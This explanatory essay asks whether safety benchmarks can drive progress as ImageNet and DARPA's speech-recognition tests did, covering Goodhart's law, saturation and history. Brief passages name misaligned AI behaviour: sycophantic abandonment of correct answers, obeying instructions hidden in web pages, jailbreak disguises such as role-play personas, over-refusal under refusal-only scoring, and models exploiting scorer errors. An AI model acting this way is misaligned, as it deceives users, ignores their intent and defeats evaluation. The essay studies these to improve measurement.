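# The argument that benchmarks drive progress, applied to AI safety

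## The argument and the terms it uses

In machine learning, a benchmark is a fixed task with test data, a scoring rule and a public comparison of results. Many researchers credit a few famous benchmarks, such as ImageNet for images and SuperGLUE for language, with focusing the field on problems that it then solved. Some people who work on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, conclude that good safety benchmarks should drive progress on the behaviour of AI systems as ImageNet did on image recognition. Safety benchmarks are already common. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes benchmarks as the usual response to the risks of AI, and as an extension of computer science's older benchmarking culture.

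At its shortest the argument is one sentence, which opens the Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics*: "Metrics drive the ML field." That sentence packs together several claims, and some of them could be true while others are false. Written out, with a name for each premise, the argument runs as follows:

1. Attention: a shared metric draws researchers to a problem.
2. Solution: general methods with more compute (the amount of calculation spent on training or running a model) then solve the problem.
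3. Measurement: a safety score can track the safety property it stands for, even when people optimize the score.
4. Uptake: researchers and AI companies will compete on that score.
5. Therefore, good safety benchmarks would bring the kind of progress on safety that earlier benchmarks brought on images and language.

The attention and solution premises are generalizations about machine learning as a whole, while the measurement and uptake premises concern safety in particular. Without the measurement premise, the argument supports only the conclusion that safety scores will rise, which has no value in itself. Without the uptake premise, a benchmark could be a good instrument and still go unused.

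Each premise needs to be tested with different evidence. A rise in papers and entrants after a benchmark appears would support the attention premise if the rise is larger than on similar problems that had no benchmark. Growth that began earlier, or that commercial demand would have produced anyway, would weaken the premise. Famous benchmarks are a biased sample, so a fair test also has to count the benchmarks that nobody adopted. The Center for AI Safety observes that a single defect, such as high cost or awkward software, can keep a benchmark from having any effect, and that the most used benchmarks attract still more use.

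Testing the solution premise requires knowing which methods raised the scores and whether the gains carry over to new data. If a general method with more compute does well on a benchmark, that is evidence for the premise. Evidence against it includes years of effort that fail to raise scores, and gains that come only from tricks fitted to the benchmark's own dataset. It is harder to determine how much of the progress would have happened without the benchmark, since compute was growing anyway.

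The measurement premise gains support if models optimized for a safety score also behave better in tests that nobody optimized for, and eventually in use. It loses support if the score rises while behaviour elsewhere stays the same, or if the score rises as models become more capable, whether or not anyone worked on safety. Uptake depends on whether companies and researchers publish the score with each release and accept drawbacks, such as a less obliging product, to raise it. If a safety benchmark were widely cited but few people tried to beat it, that would count against uptake.

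### What a benchmark consists of

In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) list four components of a benchmark and illustrate them with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from 1998. The task is to identify the digit, from 0 to 9, in a small grey image. The data consist of training images labelled with the right answers, which a system learns from, and 10,000 test images that must be kept out of training. The metric is accuracy, the share of test images that the system labels correctly. A public leaderboard ranks systems by accuracy.

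In symbols, the error of a model f on n test items is

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where xᵢ is an image, yᵢ its correct label, and ℓ the penalty for the model's answer, here 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Accuracy is one minus this error. Current methods reach about 99.87 percent on MNIST, or thirteen mistakes in 10,000.

A low error on the test images supports a conclusion about new images only under certain conditions. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three that are together sufficient: the test data are independent of the model, they are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them for the average error to stabilize. Long use of a benchmark makes the first condition less likely to hold, because researchers who watch the leaderboard adapt their next system to what worked on the test, even if they never train on a test item.

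Benchmarks for language models often depart from this pattern. Many supply only test questions, and each developer brings its own training data. The metric can also be more complex. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) uses some safety benchmarks that a simple matching rule can score. In others, a second language model grades free-form answers or the transcript of a long interaction, so the grader's errors affect the score.

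Researchers also use benchmarks in different ways. They try to raise scores on a hill-climbing benchmark, whereas they use a diagnostic benchmark to detect whether a model has some ability or fault, without optimizing for it. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers from the AI company Anthropic, makes a similar distinction between tests of what an agent can do, which should start with a low pass rate and give a team "a hill to climb", and regression tests, which should sit near 100 percent so that a drop reveals something broken. Diagnostic tests work best when they are narrow. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small test environments for algorithms that learn from human guidance, tests a single ability or failure in each task, so that a bad result points to the fault.

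The same test items can serve as a hill-climbing, regression or diagnostic test, depending on how they are used. Once a team has mastered a hill-climbing test, it can keep the items as a regression test, and a diagnostic test becomes a hill-climbing test as soon as somebody trains models to pass it. Careful experimenters therefore set aside a held-out benchmark, a test they keep from whoever is optimizing the system. In the jailbreak experiments of Chen and colleagues, which aim to stop a model from complying with disguised harmful requests, the hill-climbing benchmarks use three disguises: an adversarial string of text, a role-play persona and a rewording. Another benchmark, hidden from the optimizer, tests whether any gains carry over.

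Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* draws a related distinction between benchmarks that serve as compasses and those that serve as certificates. A compass only has to rank systems correctly, because a researcher trying to improve a system needs a direction. A certificate has to justify trust in an absolute level of performance. The attention and solution premises require only a compass. Anyone who treats a high safety score as permission to release a model needs a certificate.

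### Alignment, capability and propensity

Alignment is the degree to which a model pursues what its developers and users intend. A model falls short of alignment if it abandons a correct answer because the user disagrees, or if it follows an instruction hidden in a web page it was asked only to summarize. Most tests of alignment score a model's responses under fixed conditions. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues that such scores cannot by themselves support claims about a deployed system, where workflows, company policy and human oversight also affect outcomes.

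A model's capabilities are what it can do when it tries, as distinct from its propensities, which are what it tends to do when left to choose. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that can find the best allocation of staff to tasks but doesn't produce it because it favours one gender.

The two also have different mathematical shapes. In a standard model from the theory of testing, the probability of success on a task is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the system's capability, b the difficulty of the task, a the sharpness of the transition, and σ an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. More capability always helps. For a propensity, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two such curves,

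P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b_lower)) · σ(a(b_upper − θ)),

with A a constant that brings the peak to 1. Success is likely only while θ lies between a lower and an upper limit. Suppose a system must choose between $10 for certain, a 50 percent chance of $30 and a 1 percent chance of $500. The middle option is worth most on average, at $15. A reckless system takes the long shot and a timid one takes the $10, so both excess and deficiency of risk aversion lead to failure.

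This matters for any safety score on which higher is always better. Anthropic warns that testing only whether an agent searches the web when it should can produce an agent that searches for almost everything. Similarly, a test that rewards only refusals can produce a model that refuses requests it should answer.

Capability and alignment partly overlap in practice. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) compared how well models work out which task a user wants done. Capability explained 43 percent of the variation between models on GDPVal, a set of professional tasks, and 50 percent on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. A component unrelated to capability explained 39 percent on both, with stronger statistical support on Terminal-Bench.

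### How a score can come apart from its subject

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is named after. GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning by the share of final answers that match the key exactly. It has construct validity to the extent that those matches are evidence of reasoning. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 53.4 percent of the articles presenting them offered evidence of construct validity. Almost half of the definitions given in the articles for what was being measured were contested. Definitions in alignment benchmarks were often contested because people disagree about what a word like "harmlessness" covers.

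*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) quotes Goodhart's law in its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Height correlates with ability, but imperfectly, so the tallest candidates will on average be worse players than their height suggests.

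El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when further optimization of the measure is useless for the true goal, and strong when it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the gap between measure and goal takes extreme values. If very large gaps are not too rare, hard optimization tends to find them. This result assumes that the goal and the gap are statistically independent. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop that assumption and find that nothing essential changes when extreme values of both are rare. The measurement premise therefore requires the gap to stay tolerable under the amount of optimization the score will receive, but the score need not be perfect.

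A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them, as has happened with MNIST. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) use the index exp(−R²) to measure how tightly the top scores cluster, where R is the difference between the first and fifth scores divided by the standard error of that difference. Suppose the leader scores 92 percent on a test of 10,000 items and the fifth system scores 90. To keep very large tests from dominating, the method replaces the number of items with its square root, here 100, which makes the standard error about 4 points, R about 0.5 and the index about 0.78. The study classes an index of 0.7 or more as high, and 29 of its 60 language benchmarks reached that level.

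A high index alone does not mean that models have mastered the task. Systems can cluster at a low score, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation, and even near the maximum score, a test may be too small to show real differences between them. But if the benchmark is valid, saturation can be the success its designers hoped for.

### The bitter lesson and the need for a score

The best-known statement of the solution premise is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019). The essay argues that general methods that exploit growing compute have, in the long run, beaten methods built on human knowledge of the task, because the price of computation has steadily fallen. Built-in knowledge helps at first and pleases the researcher, but the gains level off, and the added complexity can make a system less able to use more compute. For example, the chess program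 that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. Sutton names search and learning as the two kinds of method that seem to scale without limit.

The essay's link to benchmarks comes from how search and learning work, though the essay itself doesn't argue for benchmarks. A search program generates candidates and keeps the better ones, so it needs a way to rank them. A learning system adjusts its internal numbers to reduce an error or gain a reward, so it needs a way to measure one or the other. More compute allows more candidates and more adjustments, but these don't help without a signal that separates better from worse. The rules of chess provide that signal by defining who wins, but someone has to build a way to score honesty.

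In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei generalizes this to the claim that the easier it is to check solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to solve it. Checking should be fast, easy to do for many solutions at once, and closely tied to real quality. It should also allow solutions to be ranked, and people should agree on what a good solution is. Bean and colleagues found contested definitions in alignment benchmarks, so those benchmarks may not meet the last condition.

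Compute usually optimizes a training objective rather than the benchmark. A training objective is the quantity that the training procedure pushes up or down, step by step, by changing the model, while a benchmark scores the resulting model. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that the two can differ. For example, a digit recognizer for MNIST typically trains on cross-entropy, a penalty that shrinks smoothly as the model assigns the right digit a higher probability. Accuracy would make a poor training signal because a tiny change to the model usually leaves every answer the same. Accuracy is preferred for public comparisons, however, and the Center for AI Safety advises against using cross-entropy for them because few people can say what a value of 1.8 means.

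Optimization thus happens in two loops. In the inner loop, a computer adjusts a model to improve the training objective. In the outer loop, researchers compare finished models on the benchmark and keep the methods that did best. The bitter lesson applies most directly to the inner loop, while the attention premise concerns the outer one. A benchmark for honesty could therefore attract many researchers without giving them a training signal for honesty.

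The loops can also merge. As Wei notes, anyone who can check solutions can also build an environment for reinforcement learning, so developers can turn an automatically scored test into a source of rewards. The model then adapts directly to whatever the scorer accepts, including answers it accepts by mistake. Chen and colleagues keep the loops apart. Their AI agents devise training methods, each with its own data and objective, and a separate evaluator scores the trained model. An automated monitor rejects any method that trains on benchmark data, so the agents can raise the score only through their choice of method.

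## Shared tests revive speech recognition research, 1966–2000

Speech recognition, the automatic transcription of spoken words, was one of the first areas of AI research to organize around a public score. US government funding for it dried up in the 1970s and returned in the mid-1980s, on condition that research groups use shared data and take part in regular scored comparisons. This history allows a rough comparison of periods with and without such tests.

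### Pierce's criticisms and the funding gap

John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs who had supervised the invention of the transistor, did much to end the early funding. In 1966 a committee he led published the ALPAC report on machine translation, which politely advised the government to fund realistic, fairly short-range goals. In 1969 he wrote a much harsher letter about speech recognition to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. He compared the field's appeal to funders with that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. More usefully, he complained that researchers built elaborate systems that did little or failed for obscure reasons, and that nobody gained any sure knowledge from the work.

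Funding did not stop at once. In 1971 ARPA, the Pentagon research agency later renamed DARPA, began a speech understanding project with a measurable target. The Computer History Museum's *Audrey, Alexa, Hal, and More* credits Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy system with winning the agency's challenge to recognize 1,000 words by a 1976 deadline. Frederick Jelinek ran speech recognition research at IBM, and his group attended the project's meetings without competing. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, remarks drily that the project counted as a success because it "met its goals", and judges that the best system was clearly Dragon, built by two other students at Carnegie Mellon. Meeting the target had not settled which approach other groups should adopt.

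The linguist Mark Liberman writes that US funding for speech recognition and machine translation lapsed from 1975 to 1986, and he attributes the gap to Pierce. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, agree that Pierce's criticism largely ended funders' interest, apart from the ARPA project. But that project began two years after Pierce's letter, so he can hardly be the whole explanation.

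### The common task method

Accounts differ on who had the idea that ended the gap. Liberman credits Charles Wayne, a program manager at DARPA. According to Koch and Peterson, another manager, Allen Sears, proposed a scored competition in 1985 to show the agency what it got for a small budget. They say Wayne, newly arrived from the National Security Agency, organized the first one in 1987.

The arrangement became known as the common task method. DARPA chose a task, and research groups built systems for it from shared recordings. Each group then ran its system on recordings it had not seen, and NIST, the US standards institute, acted as neutral scorer. The winner could expect a grant, but every group had to disclose its methods. Doddington's *CSR Corpus Development* describes what became DARPA's standard practice of dividing the recordings into one part for training a system, one for tuning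 it and one for the formal evaluation.

Many people disliked the plan. Engineers who shared Pierce's view doubted that measurement could make an impossible project work, and one of Liberman's colleagues complained that it was "like being in first grade again". But money was scarce, and Liberman thinks no other kind of program could have won funding in the United States at the time.

### Word error rate

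The tests needed a score that anyone could compute and nobody could argue with. For most of them it was the word error rate,

WER = (S + D + I) / N,

where S is the number of words the system replaced with a wrong word (substitutions), D the number it left out (deletions), I the number it added (insertions), and N the number of words actually spoken. Suppose a speaker says "Are there fourteen ships at sea", a sentence from one of the DARPA tests, and the system prints "Are forty ships at the sea". It has dropped "there", turned "fourteen" into "forty" and added "the". That makes three errors in six spoken words, a rate of 50 percent. A system that inserts enough words can exceed 100 percent.

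The measure counts all errors equally, so the extra "the" in the example counts as much as the wrong number, though only the wrong number would give a naval officer the wrong answer. Koch and Peterson note that researchers knew the measure was crude because it ignored meaning and a word's importance in the sentence. Later experience with spoken-dialogue systems supported this view, as some systems with only moderately good recognition still completed users' tasks and satisfied them.

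Word error rate had an advantage over many safety scores because people largely agree on what somebody said. *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (Lippmann, 1997) puts the error in the reference transcripts below 0.4 percent for sentences read from the *Wall Street Journal* and at about 4 percent for telephone conversations. Those transcripts were accurate enough to score systems with error rates of 40 percent.

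### Rules against statistics

The first contest, in 1987, had two entrants. Carnegie Mellon's system relied on hand-written rules, while the one from the company BBN used a hidden Markov model. Such a model treats speech as produced by a sequence of hidden states, roughly the successive sounds of a word, and learns from recordings how likely each state is to produce each piece of signal. BBN won narrowly, to everyone's surprise. According to Koch and Peterson, five more teams entered the following year, and the statistical system won decisively.

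Jelinek's group at IBM had worked along statistical lines since 1972. It looked for the word string W that best explains an acoustic signal A:

Ŵ = argmax P(A | W) · P(W).

The first factor, the acoustic model, is the probability that somebody saying W would produce that signal. The second, the language model, is the probability that anyone would say W. "Chips at sea" may fit the sound as well as "ships at sea", but people are less likely to say it.

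To estimate P(W), the group first expected help from grammar. A linguist on the team promised to "just make a little grammar" and never did, so the group counted words instead. It estimated the chance of each word from the two words before it, by dividing the number of times all three occurred together in a body of text by the number of times the first two did. A vocabulary of 5,000 words allows 125 billion three-word sequences, so most never occur in any text of practical size. A count of zero would force an error whenever somebody used the sequence. Jelinek describes the remedy, a weighted average of the three-word estimate with cruder ones based on word pairs and single words:

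P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) = λ₃ f(w₃ | w₁, w₂) + λ₂ f(w₃ | w₂) + λ₁ f(w₃),

where each f is a relative frequency and the weights λ add up to 1. The method improves with more text because fewer sequences go unseen, and nobody has to write a new rule. It also needs a great deal of computation, which suited IBM. By Jelinek's account, the company had taken up speech recognition partly because it feared that customers would one day have all the computing power they needed.

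This fits Sutton's bitter lesson well, but the DARPA tests did not produce the winning method. Hidden Markov models dated from the 1960s, Dragon had used them in the 1970s, and Jelinek's group had taught its approach in courses in 1980, 1983 and 1986. John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's entries, told Koch and Peterson that linguists had previously dismissed these models as "dumb engineering". The tests gave sceptics a reason to switch, because results on common data were much harder to dismiss.

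### How far error rates fell

DARPA's first widely used test of continuous speech from unfamiliar speakers was Resource Management, a set of spoken queries to a naval database with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. After five years, according to Doddington, its limits had become "painfully obvious": the language was artificial and people read it aloud instead of speaking naturally. DARPA moved on to newspaper sentences, and researchers also took up Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations between strangers. Lippmann gathered the best results for machines and people on each of these tests.

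| Test | Speech | Best machine word error rate | Human word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource Management | Read database queries | About 20%, falling to 3.6% by 1991 | 0.1% |
| North American Business News | Read newspaper sentences | 6.6% in 1995, with a close microphone | About 0.4% |
| Switchboard | Spontaneous telephone conversation | About 67% at first, about 40% by 1996 | About 4% |

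The human figures are approximate. The Resource Management figure comes from a single listener, and the business news figure from a majority vote of three.

The error rate on Resource Management fell by about 35 percent a year for roughly four years. Part of that success was due to the task, because the system with the 3.6 percent error rate used a grammar that left it an average of about 60 possible words at each point. When researchers removed the grammar, so that any of the 1,000 words could come next, the error rate was 17 percent. People listening to nonsense sentences, which also provide little context, got only 2 percent of the words wrong.

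Progress came closest to stalling on conversational speech. Six years after the 40 percent results, a system from Cambridge University won the 2002 evaluation with an error rate of 23.9 percent. The recordings were different, but the drop amounts to an improvement of only about 8 percent a year. One reason was that methods that had done well on careful reading coped poorly with the way people talk. Lippmann reports an experiment in which speakers held conversations and later read out the transcripts. A recognition system got 52.6 percent of the words wrong in the original conversations and 28.8 percent in the readings.

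Systems showed a similar weakness when conditions changed. On the 1995 business news test, a cheap microphone raised the best system's error rate from 6.6 to about 24 percent, while people's stayed below 1 percent. Lippmann notes that systems built for one collection of speech generally did worse on others, because top scores required careful tuning to each. Zweig, in *Evolution of the Performance of Automatic Speech Recognition Algorithms*, likewise found "brittleness" when systems trained on one kind of telephone speech were tested on another. The gains were real, since they held on unseen recordings of the same kind, but they carried over poorly to other kinds.

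The evaluators responded by changing the tests. NIST's chart of its evaluations, reproduced in IARPA's *Babel Overview* (2011), begins with read speech in 1988 and continues with travel enquiries, broadcasts, conversations, and speech in Arabic and Mandarin. Each harder task pushed the error rate back up. A single benchmark from 1987 would have stopped being useful within a few years, so much of the method's value came from having an institution with the money and authority to replace old tests.

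### Why researchers took part

According to Liberman, independent scoring protected funders from what Pierce had called glamour and deceit, so the program could begin, and falling error rates gave them a reason to continue it. He says researchers who had resented two tests a year then began to test their own systems every hour, because shared data and automatic scoring let them see at once whether a change had helped.

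Liberman also stresses communication and lower barriers to entry. Newcomers did not need to collect and transcribe speech or persuade rivals that a private demonstration was fair. Groups without DARPA funding also joined, to exchange methods. This is good evidence for the attention premise, because DARPA grants cannot explain why these groups took part. A count of such groups would make the evidence stronger.

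Koch and Peterson, who interviewed 45 people and analysed 90,000 papers, place the change in a longer history of AI. In the decades before, ARPA had given a few elite laboratories millions of dollars a year with few conditions. The laboratories' leaders disagreed about what intelligence was and defended their theories with toy problems, such as stacking virtual blocks. Some program managers could not judge the work, so they looked for signs of nervousness in the people presenting it. Scored tasks let researchers set aside the dispute about intelligence, because a system could win without embodying a correct theory of the mind. Clear goals also made it easier for industrial laboratories and people trained in statistics to contribute. Competitions soon spread to document search and computer vision.

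This history also includes an objection to benchmarks that critics of alignment benchmarks later took up. If researchers must beat the best score to publish, their safest choice is to make a small change to the leading method, and they get little credit for a method that is easier to explain or needs less data. Koch and Peterson argue that this helped turn AI into a "monoculture" devoted to ever larger neural networks. A later version of their paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, describes benchmarks and deep learning (the use of many-layered neural networks) as reinforcing each other.

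By Koch and Peterson's own account, several families of methods competed through the 1990s and 2000s. Benchmarks were already common then, which complicates the charge that they narrow research. Neural networks displaced the other methods only after 2012, when AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Benchmarks seem to have narrowed research once one method could benefit from far more data and computing power than its rivals could. Earlier, journals that also asked for theory, and graphs that showed how much data a method needed, had kept researchers considering more than benchmark scores.

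### Money, data and hardware

The funding gap and its end are the closest thing the argument for benchmarks has to a before-and-after comparison, but several causes changed together. AAAI, the main US society for AI research, published a summary of Liberman and Wayne's own history of the period that lists quantitative goals, strong multiyear funding, the common task method, larger data sets and faster computers. *Research Developments and Directions in Speech Recognition and Understanding, Part 1* (Baker, Deng and colleagues, 2009) gives a similar list and calls statistical methods, introduced in the early 1970s, the most significant change.

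Hardware is the easiest of these to separate from the tests, since computers would have become faster without them. Baker and colleagues put the doubling time for the computation a given sum buys at 12 to 18 months. That implies an increase of roughly 40 to 250 times between the first contest in 1987 and the business news results of 1995. Experiments that would once have taken weeks could finish within a day. Faster hardware alone would surely have produced some of the fall in error rates.

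The effect of data is harder to separate from the effect of the tests, because shared recordings were part of the method. Resource Management supplied about 4 hours of training speech. The business news collection grew from 12 hours to 62, with more than 300 million words of text for language models. Switchboard eventually reached 240 hours. DARPA paid for much of this data because the tests required it. Jelinek had also lobbied the agency for a large national collection of text, and Wayne's response led to the Linguistic Data Consortium, which still distributes such material.

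Researchers saw that gains from more data could be mistaken for gains from better methods. Doddington, who chaired the committee that planned the 1992 tests, reports that its members disagreed over training data. Some wanted every group to use the same set, so that a better score would indicate a better method. Others wanted no limit, because more data was an obvious way to improve. The committee could not agree and recommended several alternatives, which made the results harder to compare.

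Wayne's personal role also complicates the argument. Colleagues credit Wayne with finding out which government offices needed speech technology and how to persuade them to pay for it. Another manager using the same scoring rule might have lost the funding after five years, the usual length of such a program.

Jelinek's group at IBM developed the statistical approach outside the DARPA contests, with steady company funding, ample computers and its own measures of progress. Its work shows that a well-funded laboratory could make large advances without a public competition. The contests did more for groups outside IBM, which gained common data and a reason to abandon methods that scored poorly.

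## ImageNet and the rise of deep learning, 2009–2017

Computer vision had its own yearly scored competition, PASCAL VOC, from 2005. By 2010 it supplied about 20,000 images, and programs had to recognize 20 kinds of object. In 2009 Jia Deng, Fei-Fei Li and colleagues introduced ImageNet, which was far larger because they wanted it to cover most of the nouns in English. A subset of it became the test for a new yearly contest, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, whose main classification task ran from 2010 to 2017. A neural network won the 2012 contest by a wide margin, and within two years nearly every entrant used one.

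### The dataset and the score

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organizers built the dataset and the challenge. The categories came from WordNet, a database that groups English nouns into sets of synonyms and arranges them from general to specific. For each category, they queried several image search engines. To get more results, they added words from the parent category ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian.

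Search engines return many wrong pictures, so ImageNet's builders paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge whether each image showed the object. Several workers voted on each image, and harder categories needed more votes. An image of a Burmese cat needed perhaps five, and an image of a cat needed far fewer. A check of 80 categories found 99.7 percent of the labels correct. By August 2014 ImageNet held 14.2 million images in 21,841 categories.

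The challenge used 1,000 of these categories, with about 1.2 million training images, 50,000 images for tuning and, from 2011, 100,000 test images. Entrants sent their programs' guesses to a server for scoring and, as in the DARPA speech tests, never saw the test answers.

Labelling every object in a million photographs would have cost too much, so each image carried a single label. A picture labelled "strawberry" might also contain an apple, and a program could not know which to name. The organizers therefore allowed five guesses per image. The top-5 error over N test images is

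error = (1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ d(cᵢⱼ, Cᵢ),

where Cᵢ is the label of image i, cᵢ₁ to cᵢ₅ are the five guesses, and d is 0 if a guess matches the label and 1 if it doesn't. Because of the minimum, one right guess is enough. Top-1 error, which counts only the first guess, put the entrants in the same order.

Allowing five guesses per image did not remove the ambiguity in ImageNet's labels. Freiesleben and Zezulka give the example of an image of a dog sitting in a street. A program could sensibly guess two kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign, and still be marked wrong because the label names another breed. They cite an estimate that about 20 percent of ImageNet's images have more than one plausible label.

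### The winning results

The table gives the best top-5 error for each year. The figures up to 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues and cover only programs trained on the supplied images. The 2015 figure comes from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

| Year | Winner | Method | Top-5 error | Relative fall from previous winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | Hand-designed features | 28.2% | |
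| 2011 | XRCE (Xerox) | Hand-designed features | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | Deep neural network | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | Deep neural network | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | Deep neural network | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | ResNet | Deep neural network | 3.57% | 47% |

The organizers changed some categories before 2012, so the first three figures are only roughly comparable. In 2017 the winning entry had an error rate of 2.25 percent, and the organizers retired the classification task.

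The early winners relied on features designed by engineers, such as summaries of the edge directions in each patch of an image, and fed them to a fairly simple classifier. AlexNet, the 2012 entry described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012), learned its features from the raw pixels. It was a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image and passes the results through further layers of filters. Training adjusted the network's 60 million internal numbers, including those that made up the filters.

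AlexNet had an error rate of 16.4 percent when trained only on the supplied images, about 37 percent lower than the 26.2 percent of the runner-up from the University of Tokyo. Popular accounts often give AlexNet's error as 15.3 percent, which makes the reduction about 42 percent, but that version was trained on additional ImageNet pictures, so the comparison is less fair. Even without the extra pictures, AlexNet's lead was almost 10 percentage points, while less than one point separated second place from fourth.

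AlexNet's improvement on the previous winner stood out because it came from a kind of method that most of the field considered impractical. GoogLeNet and ResNet later made larger relative improvements on the winners before them.

By 2015 the winning error was also below the best human figure of 5.1 percent, which came from a single annotator who practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 test images. A second annotator, who practised on only 100, got 12.0 percent wrong. About a quarter of the first annotator's mistakes came from not realizing that the right category was on the list. Over a third involved fine distinctions, such as those between the test's 120 breeds of dog, so a program could beat the human figure partly by being better at identifying breeds.

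### The contest, the images and the graphics processors

AlexNet's victory had at least three possible causes, each with different implications for the argument that benchmarks drive progress. The contest may have changed researchers' minds, the dataset may have mattered mainly as training material, or new hardware may have made an old idea practical.

Russakovsky and colleagues list 11 teams in the ImageNet challenge in 2010, 4 in 2011 and 6 in 2012. After AlexNet won, the number rose to 24 in 2013 and 36 in 2014. The challenge had offered shared data, a shared metric and a public ranking from the start, yet participation fell after the first year. This complicates the attention premise, because most of the teams came only after a striking result. These counts miss researchers who used the images without competing. The shared metric also made AlexNet's result hard to dismiss, much as the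 DARPA tests had done for statistical speech recognition. Most of the 2013 entrants used deep convolutional networks, and by 2014 almost all did.

The rest of machine learning changed more slowly. Bao, Lu and Li (2026), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed more than 5,000 scientists who had published at leading machine-learning conferences in the decade before AlexNet. They scored each scientist's persistence from 0 to 100 by comparing the text of new papers with that of the scientist's earlier ones. From 2013 on, a ten-point increase in persistence was associated with a drop of about 1.8 percentile points in citation rank. In year-by-year estimates, the drop was near zero until 2015, then grew to about 2.8 points by 2022. Previously successful scientists were slower to adapt. The study cannot separate the influence of AlexNet's win from that of neural networks' later achievements,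 but the delay suggests that the win alone did not convert the field.

Earlier image collections were too small to train a network of AlexNet's size. A typical experiment on Caltech 101, a standard dataset of the 2000s, used 15 to 30 training images per category, whereas the 2012 ImageNet challenge supplied between 732 and 1,300. Russakovsky and colleagues say that this many images, together with efficient software and graphics processors, made it possible to train networks directly on pixels. Adding images beyond those in the challenge helped much less, lowering AlexNet's error by only 1.1 percentage points.

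The organizers separated the effect of data from that of methods more carefully in a related task, object detection, where a program must find and outline every object in a picture. The usual score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a program finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms. Between 2013 and 2014 the winning score rose from 22.6 to 43.9, but the organizers also enlarged the training set. When two teams retrained an unchanged program on the larger set, their scores rose by 3.7 and 3.1 points. Adding the classification images raised the scores of two other programs by 1.3 and 3.4 points. Another comparison held the data fixed, and one team gained nearly 6 points by improving its method. More data therefore explains only part of the 21-point rise.

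The third possible cause is graphics processors, chips designed to draw images for video games. They perform many simple multiplications at once, which neural networks also require. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that an idea can win because it suits the hardware and software of its day, even if another idea is better. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies this argument to AlexNet, as a case in which available chips sped up research by making one approach practical.

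Graphics processors alone were not enough to win by AlexNet's margin. In 2011 a University of Amsterdam team used one to train its entry for a task that required locating objects, and won with hand-designed features and a conventional classifier. The hardware helped most with methods whose results improved with far more computation, which fits Sutton's bitter lesson.

Hooker's argument also qualifies the solution premise, because a benchmark can identify the best method only for existing machines, and another method might have won on different ones. Hooker warns that as chips become more specialized, ideas that don't suit them become increasingly expensive to pursue. Her evidence is a set of historical cases in which unsuitable hardware delayed good ideas. These cases make a hardware lottery in 2012 plausible, but they don't include a better method that lost that year.

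These causes also depended on one another, so it makes little sense to assign each a percentage of the credit for AlexNet's victory. A large network would have had too little to learn from without a million images, and would have taken too long to train without fast chips.

### How much came from more compute

For the progress after AlexNet, a rough division is possible. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted a statistical model to the results of 124 programs tested on ImageNet. It treats top-1 accuracy P as a product of two S-shaped curves,

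P ≈ σ(C) · σ(D), with C = α₁ + α_year · (year − 2012) + α_compute · log(compute).

D has the same form as C, with the number of training images in place of compute, so a shortage of either compute or data limits accuracy. The year terms represent algorithms. If a program from 2015 does better than one from 2012 with equal compute and data, the difference counts as an improvement in methods.

Dividing a gain between algorithms and compute is difficult because each one's contribution depends on which change comes first. Suppose, with invented figures, that an old program scores 57 percent. A new algorithm alone would raise this to 70, more compute alone to 62, and both together to 80. The algorithm adds 13 points if it comes first and 18 if it comes second. Erdil and Besiroglu average each change's contribution over all possible orders, a method known as Shapley values. In this example, they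 would credit 15.5 of the 23 points to the algorithm and 7.5 to compute.

| Comparison | Gain in accuracy (points) | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet50 | 23.7 | 65% | 35% | none added |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 27.6 | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 6.6 | 25% | 50% | 25% |

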